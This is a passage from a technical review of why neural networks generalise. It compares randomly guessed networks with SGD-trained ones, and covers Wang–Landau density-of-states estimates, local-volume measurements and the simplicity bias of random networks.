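Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by ten multiplies g by ten, which changes the loss but none of the network's answers. For an image with g = 1, the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.00005. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the weights in each layer by their norm before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss and compared the two methods within each bin.

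Within each loss bin, SGD and guessed networks had similar accuracy. Accuracy was higher in bins with lower loss, even though every network had zero training error. Chiang and colleagues explain in their slides that without the bins, SGD would have done "much much better", because most of the guessed networks had a high loss. Zero training error is a loose threshold, and most random networks that meet it only just do so, whereas SGD can keep reducing the loss after it has eliminated the last error.

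Keeping only the guesses in a low-loss bin is generate-and-check with a stricter check. The proof about the posterior still applies, so these networks are random draws from the prior restricted to that bin. The binned comparison therefore supports the claim that, at equal loss, random networks generalise as well as those trained with SGD. This could be true even if SGD were essential in practice, because SGD reaches low losses that guessing rarely finds.

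### Searches that don't use gradients

Guessing was too slow with more images or classes, so Chiang and colleagues tried two other methods that don't use gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time. Random Greedy Search tries random changes to the best network found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD.

These results suggest that gradients aren't necessary for good generalisation, but they don't test the volume hypothesis, as Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. Both methods change the weights in small steps, so they don't return a random member of the accepted set. They might share a bias with SGD because all three improve a network gradually.

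### Why SGD did no better than guessing

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that the starting weights had made SGD perform worse. They used eight training images of the digit 0 and eight of the digit 7. With each method they collected 2,000 LeNets that labelled all 16 images correctly, and tested them on 2,008 other images of the same digits. SGD went through the training images 60 times, two at a time, with a fixed learning rate and no extra techniques for improving generalisation.

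When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 82.8% for guessing. Switching to Kaiming initialisation raised SGD's accuracy to 96.3% but barely changed the accuracy of guessing. Kaiming initialisation is a standard method that adjusts the range of the starting weights to the number of inputs each neuron receives.

With 2,000 networks, the standard error of each average is at most 1.1 percentage points, however much the individual networks vary. Chance could therefore explain the original gap of 0.8 points but not the new gap of 13.5. This calculation covers only the randomness in the weights, because every network had the same 16 training images. Peleg and Hein found the same pattern with 4 and 32 images, with the digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of classes from CIFAR-10.

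The starting weights matter because the size of an SGD step depends on how steeply the loss falls as g rises. This slope is 1/(1 + exp(g)), which is 0.38 when g is 0.5 but only 2 × 10^−9 when g is 20. Weights between −1 and 1 produce very large scores, so as soon as SGD gets all the training images right, the slope almost vanishes and the weights stop changing. In effect, the original study compared guessing with an SGD run that stalled soon after it passed the check.

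Peleg and Hein also tried starting weights between −0.2 and 0.2. This divides the weights in each of LeNet's five layers by five, and so divides the scores by about 5^5, or 3,125. SGD then trained properly. The change doesn't affect guessing, because shrinking both scores by the same factor doesn't change which is higher.

Stalling may not fully explain the original result. If SGD had stalled as badly in the original runs as in the replication, the two plain averages would have been almost equal, and Chiang and colleagues would have had little need for bins. They remarked that SGD would have done much better without them, which suggests that their SGD runs reached lower losses than the replicated ones. Pakman and colleagues cited no reply from Chiang and colleagues when they reviewed the dispute in 2026, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

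Peleg and Hein also compared guessed networks with SGD-trained networks at equal loss. With proper starting weights, SGD ended at losses so much lower than those of the guesses that the two ranges barely overlapped. They therefore looked at SGD after only one pass through the training images, or eight steps, when its losses were in a similar range to those of the guesses. The SGD-trained networks were still more accurate at the same loss, which counts against even the conditional claim, at least for these digits.

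### Starting SGD from a successful guess

Peleg and Hein took 500 guessed networks that already labelled all 16 training images correctly and trained them further with SGD. Almost every network improved, and average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, which would not be expected if nearly all fits were equally good. The results looked the same as those of SGD runs from ordinary starting weights, so starting from a perfect fit gave no advantage.

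Peleg and Hein conclude that networks that generalise as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the accepted volume. This is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for tasks of this size, if "generalising well" means doing as well as SGD. The hypothesis looks better under a lower standard. Chance gives 50% accuracy on the test images, a typical random fit 82.8%, and a network trained well with SGD 96.3%. Random fits therefore achieve 33 of the 46 percentage points between chance and SGD, which the architecture and the 16 images are enough to explain. But SGD also reduces the error from 17.2% to 3.7%, which would matter more to a user who needs reliable answers.

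### Two ways to normalise the loss

The studies also disagree about whether guessing improves as networks get wider. Chiang and colleagues found that it does when they compared networks of different widths within the same loss bin, but Peleg and Hein attribute this result to how the loss was normalised.

The normalised score is meant to reflect how far an image is from the **decision boundary**, where the network's answer changes. If the score difference g can change by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves, then the image is at least g/L from the boundary. The smallest such L is the network's **Lipschitz constant**.

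Chiang and colleagues in effect divide g by the product of the norms of all the layers, where a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This product is never smaller than L, but it can be far larger, and the gap tends to grow with width. For example, a layer that passes on 100 signals unchanged doesn't stretch distances, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its norm is 10. With 400 signals, the norm is 20. Dividing by the product therefore makes a wider network's margin look smaller, even if the network computes the same function as a narrower one.

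Peleg and Hein instead divide by the steepest slope of g at any training or test image. This slope is usually much closer to L, but it may be too small, because g could be steeper elsewhere. The result is an estimate of the distance to the boundary and no longer a guaranteed minimum.

In a fixed bin of the original normalised loss, guessed networks become more accurate as they get wider, but in a fixed bin of the Lipschitz-normalised loss they become less accurate. The likely reason is that width shifts the whole distribution of losses. Under the original method, wider networks have higher losses, so a fixed low-loss bin contains only the most exceptional of them. Under the Lipschitz method, losses fall slightly with width, so the same bin contains more ordinary networks.

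For this reason, Peleg and Hein base their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all accepted networks, which doesn't require normalisation. They agree that the original method is fine for comparing networks with the same architecture. The result about starting weights appears with both methods, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Width and depth

Without bins, Peleg and Hein found that SGD generalised better and its margins grew as LeNet got wider. The accuracy of guessing stayed about the same, except for a slight improvement on CIFAR-10 up to a third of LeNet's full width. SGD and guessing differed in the same way on a fully connected network and a small ResNet. The LeNets for the digits had between 269 and 43,746 weights, and even the smallest version could fit any labelling of the training sets they used. For each width and size of training set, they collected 100 fitting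 networks with each method, and they repeated this with four different sets of images.

Random fits didn't improve with width, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. When they trained the narrowest network on 400 images, it fitted them all and generalised well. Good weight settings therefore exist even in the narrowest network, but SGD doesn't find them with a few dozen images. Peleg and Hein ask whether a different optimiser could. If so, large networks might owe part of their advantage to the limitations of SGD.

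The experiment also measured the acceptance probability, which is the fraction of drawn networks that fitted the training set. This hardly changed with width either. Adding an image to the training set multiplies the acceptance probability by the share of accepted networks that label the new image correctly, and on average this share is their test accuracy. So if accuracy is the same at every width for every size of training set, the acceptance probability should be about the same too.

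The narrow-teacher theorem gives a weaker guarantee for wider students, but it counts only networks that copy the teacher in one particular way. The measured probability includes every network that fits the training set, and it stayed level as the number of weights grew more than 160-fold.

Depth had a different effect. Peleg and Hein started from a LeNet at a third of its full width and repeatedly removed the largest layer, which reduced the network from 4,753 weights to 198. Guessing always did worse with more layers. SGD could do equally well with more layers on an easy pair of digits such as 0 and 7, but it did worse on 3 and 5 and on CIFAR-10. Deeper networks also had smaller margins and a lower acceptance probability.

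Peleg and Hein attribute this effect to the architecture, since it appears whether or not SGD does the training. The number of weights is unlikely to be the cause, because widening the network added far more weights without hurting the random fits. But removing a layer also changes the mix of convolutional and fully connected layers, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of depth. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general, since deeper networks often do better with more data. They suspect the same would hold for random fits, but guessing weights is too slow to test this.

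Other experiments gave conflicting results for both width and depth. In Alexander and colleagues' matrix problems, width hurt generate-and-check and depth helped it. Pakman and colleagues estimated volumes for networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and found that wider networks generalised somewhat better and that depth had mixed effects. They attributed the difference from Peleg and Hein's results to the particular networks and datasets. This seems reasonable, because width and depth change the prior, and whether that helps depends on which function the learner is trying to find. Deep matrix products suited a low-rank matrix, but there is no reason to expect a deep LeNet to suit pictures of birds and ships in the same way.

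### How far guessing can go

These experiments draw exact samples, an advantage over all other ways of studying the volume hypothesis for real networks. The only uncertainty about the average is sampling error, which more guesses reduce.

The disadvantage is the number of guesses needed, which depends on how accurate the random fits are. If 82.8% of the accepted networks label the next image correctly, adding that image makes the search about 1.2 times as long. At that rate, going from 16 images to 32 would take about 20 times as many guesses, or fewer if accuracy improves as images are added. It would take 65,536 times as many if the networks labelled each new image by coin toss.

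Guessing can go further on easy tasks than on hard ones. Peleg and Hein's main experiments stopped at 32 images, which Pakman and colleagues describe as the limit of these experiments. In an appendix, however, Peleg and Hein extended the task with the digits 0 and 7 to 128 images and found the same trends for width and depth. Coin tosses would label all 128 images correctly about once in 3 × 10^38 attempts, so guessing could not have found such a network unless random weights strongly favoured functions that separate these two digits. This is direct evidence that the prior favours some functions over others, even though its typical fits are worse than SGD's.

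At 128 images, the certificate based on the number of tries also starts to be informative. If a search succeeded within a million tries, the certificate would bound the true error at 24% with 95% confidence. The same search with 16 images would give no useful bound.

The search is much harder with more classes. Pakman and colleagues estimate that, for their smallest network, a typical random fit to 30 digits from all ten classes classifies only 28.5% of test images correctly, so fitting a thirty-first image would make the search about three and a half times as long.

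Since 2024, direct-sampling experiments have mostly used simpler models, such as the 5 × 5 matrices of Alexander and colleagues and the small linear networks of Yoshida and colleagues, rather than larger sets of images.

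## Estimating volumes when guessing is too slow

When there are too many images to fit by guessing, researchers study random fits using methods that physicists developed to count the possible states of magnets and proteins. These methods move step by step through weight space and visit rare weight settings far more often than random guessing would. They then correct for this oversampling when estimating how common each kind of setting is.

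### The density of states

In physics, a system's **density of states** is the number of its arrangements that have a given energy. Pakman and colleagues apply the idea to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They define g(A, Q) as the number of weight settings that label exactly A training images and Q test images correctly. For a network with N weights, the values of g over all pairs (A, Q) add up to 2^N.

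Under a uniform prior, this table determines the average behaviour of generate-and-check. In the row for networks that fit every training image, the total divided by 2^N is the acceptance probability p, and the spread of that total over Q gives the distribution of test accuracy among accepted networks. If nearly all of that total lies at high test accuracy, the volume hypothesis is true for that task.

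Nobody could fill in the table by trying every setting, because even the smallest network that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 weights, and so about 10^22,866 settings.

### The Wang–Landau algorithm

Wang and Landau introduced the standard tool for this problem in *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm to calculate the density of states*. Their idea is easiest to see in a toy network with 20 binary weights, each of which determines the label of one training image. Of the network's 1,048,576 possible settings, 184,756 get exactly ten images right, 20 get nineteen right, and one gets all twenty right. Random guessing would find the perfect setting about once in a million tries.

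Suppose for now that these counts are known. A walker flips one weight at random and checks how many images the new setting gets right. If the old number was A and the new one is A′, it accepts the flip with probability

min(1, g(A) / g(A′))

so it always moves to a rarer level and only sometimes moves to a more common one. From nineteen right, the chance of picking the one wrong weight is 1/20, and the walker always accepts that flip. From twenty right, every flip leads back to nineteen, but the walker accepts it only 1/20 of the time. The two rates are equal, so in the long run the walker spends as much time at twenty as at nineteen. The same is true of every neighbouring pair of levels. The walker therefore has a perfect fit one twenty-first of the time.

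In practice the counts are unknown, and the algorithm learns them during the walk:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair (A, Q), set an update factor f to e (about 2.718), and start an empty histogram of visits.
2. Flip a few weights at random, and accept or reject the change with the formula above, using the current estimate of g for the old and new pairs.
3. Multiply g for the walker's current pair by f, and add one to that pair's count in the histogram.
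4. When the histogram is nearly flat, usually meaning that no count is below 80% of the average, empty it and replace f with its square root.
5. Repeat from line 2 until f is very close to 1.

Line 3 makes the walker less likely to return to pairs it has visited often. The time it spends at a pair is proportional to the true number of settings there divided by the estimate of g, so if it spends equal time at every pair, the estimate must be proportional to the true number. Large updates at the start move the walker quickly across the whole range, and smaller ones later refine the estimate.

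The method gives only the ratios between values of g, because multiplying every g by the same constant leaves the acceptance probabilities unchanged. For the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, Wang and Landau set the constant using the fact that exactly two states have the lowest energy. On a 32 × 32 grid of spins, their estimate of the logarithm of g differed from the exact value by 0.035% on average.

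### Linked walkers

A single walker may take too long to cross a wide range. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, divide the range into overlapping windows, each with its own walkers and its own estimate of g. From time to time, two walkers in neighbouring windows try to exchange their settings. If walker i holds setting X and walker j holds Y, they swap with probability

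min(1, [g_i(X) / g_i(Y)] × [g_j(Y) / g_j(X)])

where g_i(X) is walker i's current estimate for the level of setting X. This rule leaves each walker's long-run distribution unchanged. Swaps let a setting that is stuck in one window travel through the others and return by a different route. For a model of a protein on a surface, one walker had not finished after a year of computing time, while the linked walkers all finished within a month.

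Pakman and colleagues used four or six linked walkers, one on each graphics processor. They joined the windows by shifting each curve of log g up or down until it matched its neighbours where they overlapped, then averaging the overlapping parts.

### Results for 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Their base network has one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected ones. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer but only 324 weights, and a wider version doubles the hidden layer, for a total of 151,862 weights. Each walker flipped three to nine weights at a time, so that it accepted about 40% of its proposals. Each step required running the network on 10,000 test images. The runs for 300 and 600 training images took 11 to 27 days.

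The table gives test accuracy in per cent. In each cell, the first figure is the most common accuracy among random networks that fit the whole training set, the second is the average for gradient descent on the full training set, and the third is the average for SGD:

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
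| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

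Random fits improve much with more data, and the lead of gradient descent and SGD over them narrows. Averaged over the six rows, gradient descent leads by 26.8 percentage points with 30 images, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. For SGD, the lead falls from 23.2 to 10.2 and then to 8.5. Most of the narrowing happens before 300 images, and between 300 and 600, four of the twelve individual gaps widen, the largest from 8.3 to 12.6 points (gradient descent with the deeper network on MNIST). These increases may be noise, because accuracy varied by several points between training runs in some of these cases.

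Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The gap in accuracy between gradient descent and a typical random fit does narrow, but part of this is inevitable because both accuracies are rising towards 100%. The error rates give a less clear picture. In the base network on MNIST, a typical random fit makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. In every row, gradient descent also does better with 300 images than a typical random fit does with 600, so switching to it still helps more than doubling the data.

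These comparisons also depend on how well the gradient methods worked. Binary weights are hard to train because gradient descent works by making small changes, and a binary weight can only flip. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, makes the small changes to that copy, and runs the network with the copies' signs. The results varied widely, with a spread of 10 points for SGD in the deeper network with 30 MNIST images. A better training method could widen the gaps. Gradient descent on the full training set beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the randomness of SGD doesn't explain the advantage over random fits.

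The estimates confirm that direct guessing could not have reached these sizes. The base network's results on MNIST suggest that between 66.6% and 75.0% of accepted networks label each new image correctly. If so, going from 300 images to 600 takes at least 10^37 times as many guesses.

### How reliable the estimates are

Nobody has an exact answer for networks of this size, so confidence in the results depends on internal checks. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f fell from 1 to 2^−17, or about 0.000008. They also ran the whole procedure four times for one case, the deeper network with 30 MNIST images, to show how much the curves typically vary.

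Pakman and colleagues describe the algorithm as provably convergent, citing Jacob and Ryder (2011), *The Wang-Landau algorithm reaches the flat histogram criterion in finite time*. That paper proves only that the histogram eventually becomes flat under a suitable update rule, so f keeps shrinking. Other common rules can leave the histogram uneven forever. Pakman and colleagues use a suitable rule, but the proof also assumes that a single proposal could reach any setting from any other, and their walker flips at most nine weights per proposal. Jacob and Ryder expect that their assumptions can be relaxed.

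A flat histogram doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Belardinelli and Pereyra, in *Wang-Landau algorithm*, show that with the usual square-root rule the error eventually stops falling. Taking the square root of f halves ln f, which is the size of each correction to ln g. The corrections in all later rounds therefore have a limited total, which may be too small to undo a chance error from an early round. Requiring a flatter histogram doesn't solve this problem, and *On the non-convergence of the Wang-Landau algorithms with multiple random walkers* (2016) finds that using several walkers doesn't either. Shrinking ln f more slowly, in proportion to 1/t after t steps, solves it. The total possible correction then has no upper limit, and the error keeps falling in proportion to 1/√t.

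Pakman and colleagues used the square-root rule, so some error probably remains. This error matters less for them than for a physicist who needs precise values of g, because they need only the position of the peak. An error large enough to erase a gap of 10 points would probably have made the four runs disagree, at least in the case they repeated.

The restricted range is a more serious concern. To save time, Pakman and colleagues let the walkers visit only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band about 10 points wide. Vogel and colleagues warn that narrow windows can keep a walker from settings that it could reach only by leaving the window. Swaps help only if some window includes a region where walkers can move freely between settings. Five errors are a sixth of a training set of 30 images, but less than 1% of a set of 600. If the networks that fit 600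 images well form separate groups, with only worse fits between them, a walker could remain in the group where it started. The repeated runs used 30 images, where this is least likely.

Pakman and colleagues chose the band of test accuracies by trial and error so that it contained the peak, and they would have missed a second peak outside it. Most of the accuracies that gradient descent reaches also lie outside the band. For the base network with 300 MNIST images, the band ran from 62.0% to 71.9%, while gradient descent reached 83.2%, so the results don't show what share of random fits do as well as gradient descent. That share could even fall as gradient descent's lead over the peak shrinks, because the peak also became sharper with more data in every case they studied, and a 10-point lead over a narrow peak can be rarer than a 27-point lead over a broad one.

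Restricting the range also leaves the acceptance probability unknown, since the values of g add up to 2^N only over the whole table. An earlier study, *Density of states in neural networks* (2024), used the Wang–Landau algorithm for training error alone. This approach seems to give some insight into generalisation, although Pakman and colleagues say it gives none. A curve that covers every level of training error gives p, and the PAC-Bayes theorem turns p into a bound on the true error, even if the bound is loose.

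Binary weights make counting possible, but they also define an unusual prior. No weight can be zero, so random draws can't disconnect a surplus neuron in the way the narrow-teacher theorem relies on. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from ordinary ones and leave real-valued weights to future work.

### Real-valued weights and the high-entropy advantage

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion for real-valued weights. It used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate volumes for a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. The **entropy** of a group of weight settings is the logarithm of its volume. Among groups with no training errors, those with the highest entropy had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth.

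Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks with a method based on molecular dynamics, which physicists use to simulate moving atoms. The weights take the place of the atoms' positions, and all move at once. Fixed bounds on the weights keep the total volume finite. As in the Wang–Landau algorithm, the simulation estimates the density as it runs and uses the estimate to spread its visits evenly. This produces a map of entropy against training loss and test performance.

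At low training loss, the networks with the highest entropy usually did as well as those trained with SGD or similar methods, or better. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage. If they are right, a network drawn at random from the low-loss region would generalise at least as well as one trained in the ordinary way, which is the strongest form of the volume hypothesis. In one task, however, the advantage shrank as the network grew and was gone by a width of about 1,000 neurons. The journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), also reports that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

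Pakman and colleagues attribute the conflict with Peleg and Hein, whose guessed networks did worse than networks trained with SGD, to the amount of data. Peleg and Hein mostly used 32 images or fewer, and Yang and colleagues used more. The amount of data can explain only part of the conflict, because the molecular-dynamics study used training sets of 40 to 2,500 examples, with 250 images for MNIST. Random fits in the binary networks were still 8 to 17 points behind gradient descent with 300 MNIST images.

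The studies also differ in network size. Yang and colleagues' MNIST network had 362 weights, about 1/200 as many as the smallest binary network. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width while random fits hardly do, so SGD's lead should be smallest in a very narrow network. The fading advantage in wide networks fits this pattern.

The studies also use different checks. Pakman and colleagues count every network that makes no training errors, however small the margin by which it classifies the images correctly. Yang and colleagues use the stricter standard of low training loss. When Chiang and colleagues sorted guessed networks by loss, those with lower loss were more accurate, and a molecular-dynamics simulation can reach losses that guessing would never find. Random fits could therefore be less accurate than SGD at zero training error but match it at low loss. An experiment that varied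 the amount of data, the width and the check separately could show which matters most.

High-entropy networks may also differ from trained ones in ways that test accuracy doesn't capture. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) and then had to memorise some noisy examples. Networks sampled for high entropy kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a standard gradient method, fell to about 75%.

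### The volume around one trained network

The density of states measures the total volume of all settings with the same accuracies, wherever they are in weight space. **Local volume** measures only the neighbourhood of one particular network. The two measures can rank good and bad fits in opposite orders. Suppose good fits occupy one region of volume 1,000, while bad fits occupy a million separate regions of volume 1. A good fit then has a thousand times the local volume of a bad one, but generate-and-check, which depends on total volume, would return a bad fit 99.9% of the time.

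*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* defines the neighbourhood by the network's behaviour. Starting from the trained network, Scherlis and Belrose move in a straight line in a random direction until the outputs differ from the original by a set amount, usually an average relative entropy of 0.01. They repeat this for many directions and average r^n, where r is the distance travelled and n is the number of dimensions. The volume is proportional to this average. They also weight each part of the neighbourhood by the distribution used to initialise the weights, so the result is the probability of drawing a network in the neighbourhood at random.

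The average is hard to estimate because the longest directions dominate it. The smallest network tested has 4,810 weights, so a direction that reaches 1% further counts about 6 × 10^20 times as much. A sample of a few hundred directions will almost certainly miss the rare ones that contribute most of the volume. Estimates are correct on average, but a typical one can be too small by millions of orders of magnitude.

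Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for it afterwards. They find these directions using quantities the Adam optimiser already records during training. By Markov's inequality, an estimate that is right on average is very unlikely to be far too large, so the method that gives the larger answer is almost certainly more accurate.

For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability at one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits needed to store an ordinary weight exactly. Either the starting distribution describes trained weights badly, or the estimate is still far too low. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. The figure also isn't the acceptance probability for Pythia's training loss, because many other weight settings could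 reach the same loss.

Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and sabotaged one of them using the method of Huang and colleagues. The sabotaged network had the larger local volume for much of training, but ended with the smaller one. The order changed after about 30,000 steps, when the sabotaged network began to overfit. In both networks, as in Pythia, local volume tended to fall during training.

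### Local volume and the amount of data

Sabotaged networks have to satisfy extra demands, which might shrink their volumes whether those demands are good or bad. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tests this by adding correctly labelled examples instead. Fan, Sandlund and Ko trained networks on different amounts of data, then measured their volumes on the same small training set. They defined a network's volume as the size of the region around it where the training loss stays below 0.1 (0.01 for modular arithmetic), again measured along straight lines.

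Extra correct data also reduced the volume. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images fits any 60 of them, but the region of low loss on those 60 images is smaller around it than around a network trained on the 60 alone. The network with the smaller volume has a test accuracy of 97.7%, against 67.5% for the other. Wrongly labelled examples reduced the volume much more than the same number of correct ones, so the earlier comparisons with sabotaged networks are still informative about bad fits.

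This contradicts the idea that flat regions always contain the best networks, but it supports another part of the volume hypothesis, that training tends to end in large regions. On a small training set, large regions contain mediocre networks, and excellent ones exist but are hard to find. More data shrinks the mediocre regions faster than the excellent ones, until the excellent ones are the largest left. Pakman and colleagues' totals are consistent with this for small training sets, where most random networks that fit the data generalise poorly.

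For images, the shrinkage followed a power law over three orders of magnitude. The longest distance to the edge of the region was proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples and α was about −0.18 for a fully connected network on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, ten times as much data therefore shortened this distance by about a third. In a network with 10,000 weights, that would divide the volume by more than 10^1,800. Convolutional networks, which generalised better, had α closer to zero.

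The pattern did not hold for two other tasks, modular arithmetic and separating points on a rolled-up spiral. With enough data, training ended in regions smaller than the ones reached by networks trained on larger sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these small regions that their total volume is still the largest. This is possible, and the differences in size were comparable to the variation between runs. But the method can't count regions, so it can't confirm the explanation, and almost any failure of the prediction could be explained away by assuming enough uncounted regions. In modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 500 hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose sharply while local volume fell.

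Measuring along straight lines also misses any part of a region that lies around a corner. Fan and colleagues argue that this matters little when the differences are as large as they are for images. It matters more for the two tasks where the differences are small.

### Does volume explain anything?

Even a perfect estimate of g(A, Q) would not explain why good fits are common. Each weight setting computes one function, so we can group the settings by function and consider how much prior mass each function receives. The total mass of all functions with a given training and test accuracy is g(A, Q) divided by 2^N. The density of states therefore summarises the prior over functions, grouped by how well they agree with the labels.

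This is why Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Saying that random fits generalise because most of them generalise is tautological, and volume is ill-defined because g(A, Q) depends on the test labels, unlike the prior over functions. They likewise interpret the sharper peaks in their results as the prior concentrating on fewer functions when the data rule out others.

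The measurements are still useful. Researchers can't list the functions that a network with 76,000 weights can compute, let alone find the mass of each, but they can estimate how test accuracy varies among the fits.

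## Does gradient descent behave like posterior sampling?

The prior mass of each function can be calculated exactly for a very small network. A reader's comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* does this for a single neuron with two yes-or-no inputs, drawing both weights and the offset uniformly between −1 and 1. The neuron outputs "yes" for every input with probability 13/48, but computes OR with probability 2/48 and AND with probability 1/48. By symmetry, it outputs "no" for every input with probability 13/48 too, so these two constant functions have more than half of the prior mass, out of the 14 functions the neuron can compute. Larger networks show a similar imbalance. If SGD reaches each function about as often as random draws from the posterior would, this imbalance could explain much of why trained networks generalise.

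### Random weights and simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits. This gives 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) functions, almost all of which the network can express. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function came up.

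The function in place r of the frequency ranking had a probability close to

1 / (88.7 × r)

where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions. If this holds for the whole ranking, the prior probabilities run from about 1% down to less than 10^−40, a range of about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can confirm only about the first eight of these, and the rest is extrapolation.

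All the frequent functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this with Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low for a string that repeats a few patterns and high for a string of coin tosses. They had expected the result from earlier work by Dingle and colleagues, which gives an upper limit on how often a simple map with random inputs produces a particular output:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

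Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The limit means that a complex function can't have a large prior mass. A prior that gives every function the same probability also satisfies the limit, so the sampling experiment was necessary to show that the network has any bias.

The theory behind this limit uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, which no algorithm can compute. The experiments instead measure Lempel–Ziv complexity, which detects only some kinds of regularity. In a comment on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, John Wentworth says that calling the measured quantity Kolmogorov complexity is misleading, and Mingard, who led two of the later studies, largely agrees. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several other measures also correlate with prior probability,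 including the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. This partly answers Sterkenburg and colleagues' objection that simplicity depends on the language of description, but the measures sometimes disagree, and nobody knows which best describes real data.

The same study estimated acceptance probabilities for real images and turned them into PAC-Bayes bounds. With 10,000 training images sorted into two classes, the error bound for a convolutional network was 13.4% on handwritten digits, where the true error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where it was 32.0%. Working backwards from these bounds gives acceptance probabilities of roughly 10^−620 for the digits and 10^−2,880 for CIFAR-10. Coin tosses would match all the labels with probability 10^−3,010. Random networks are therefore far more likely than coin tosses to match all the correct labels, by a much larger factor on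 the digits than on CIFAR-10, but both probabilities are too small to find a fit by guessing in practice.

The bounds apply to random draws from the posterior. To apply them to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error.

### Architectures without the bias

Some architectures do not favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) sampled random networks with two inputs and evaluated each on a grid of points to produce a greyscale picture. They measured how much fine detail each picture contained, by breaking it down into waves or polynomials, and how well it compressed. The measures agreed closely.

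Almost all random ReLU networks produced simple pictures, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each layer, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, increased complexity. Width did not affect complexity, which fits Peleg and Hein's finding that networks found by guessing hardly improved as they got wider.

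Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. Its weights set the strength and position of waves of every frequency, so random weights produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is practically useless. They report that Chiang and colleagues' results with guessed networks can be reproduced with a different loss function but not with this architecture. If gradient descent had a strong preference of its own for simple functions, it should have helped here.

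A preference for simplicity can also hurt generalisation. In one task, the label depended on the remainder when a sum of integers was divided by 10, 7 or 4, and smaller divisors made the pattern change more rapidly. ReLU networks fit all three training sets perfectly but generalised only with the divisor 10. Some networks with other activations generalised in all three cases after Teney and colleagues tuned a constant that raises the complexity of random functions. Others failed even after tuning, so the right level of complexity isn't enough to ensure generalisation.

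Untrained language models have a similar bias. Teney and colleagues took GPT-2 with freshly drawn random weights, gave it one random token, and had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most likely next token. Across 1,000 such sequences, the output was relatively compressible, more so with ReLU activations and less so with tanh or sine.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

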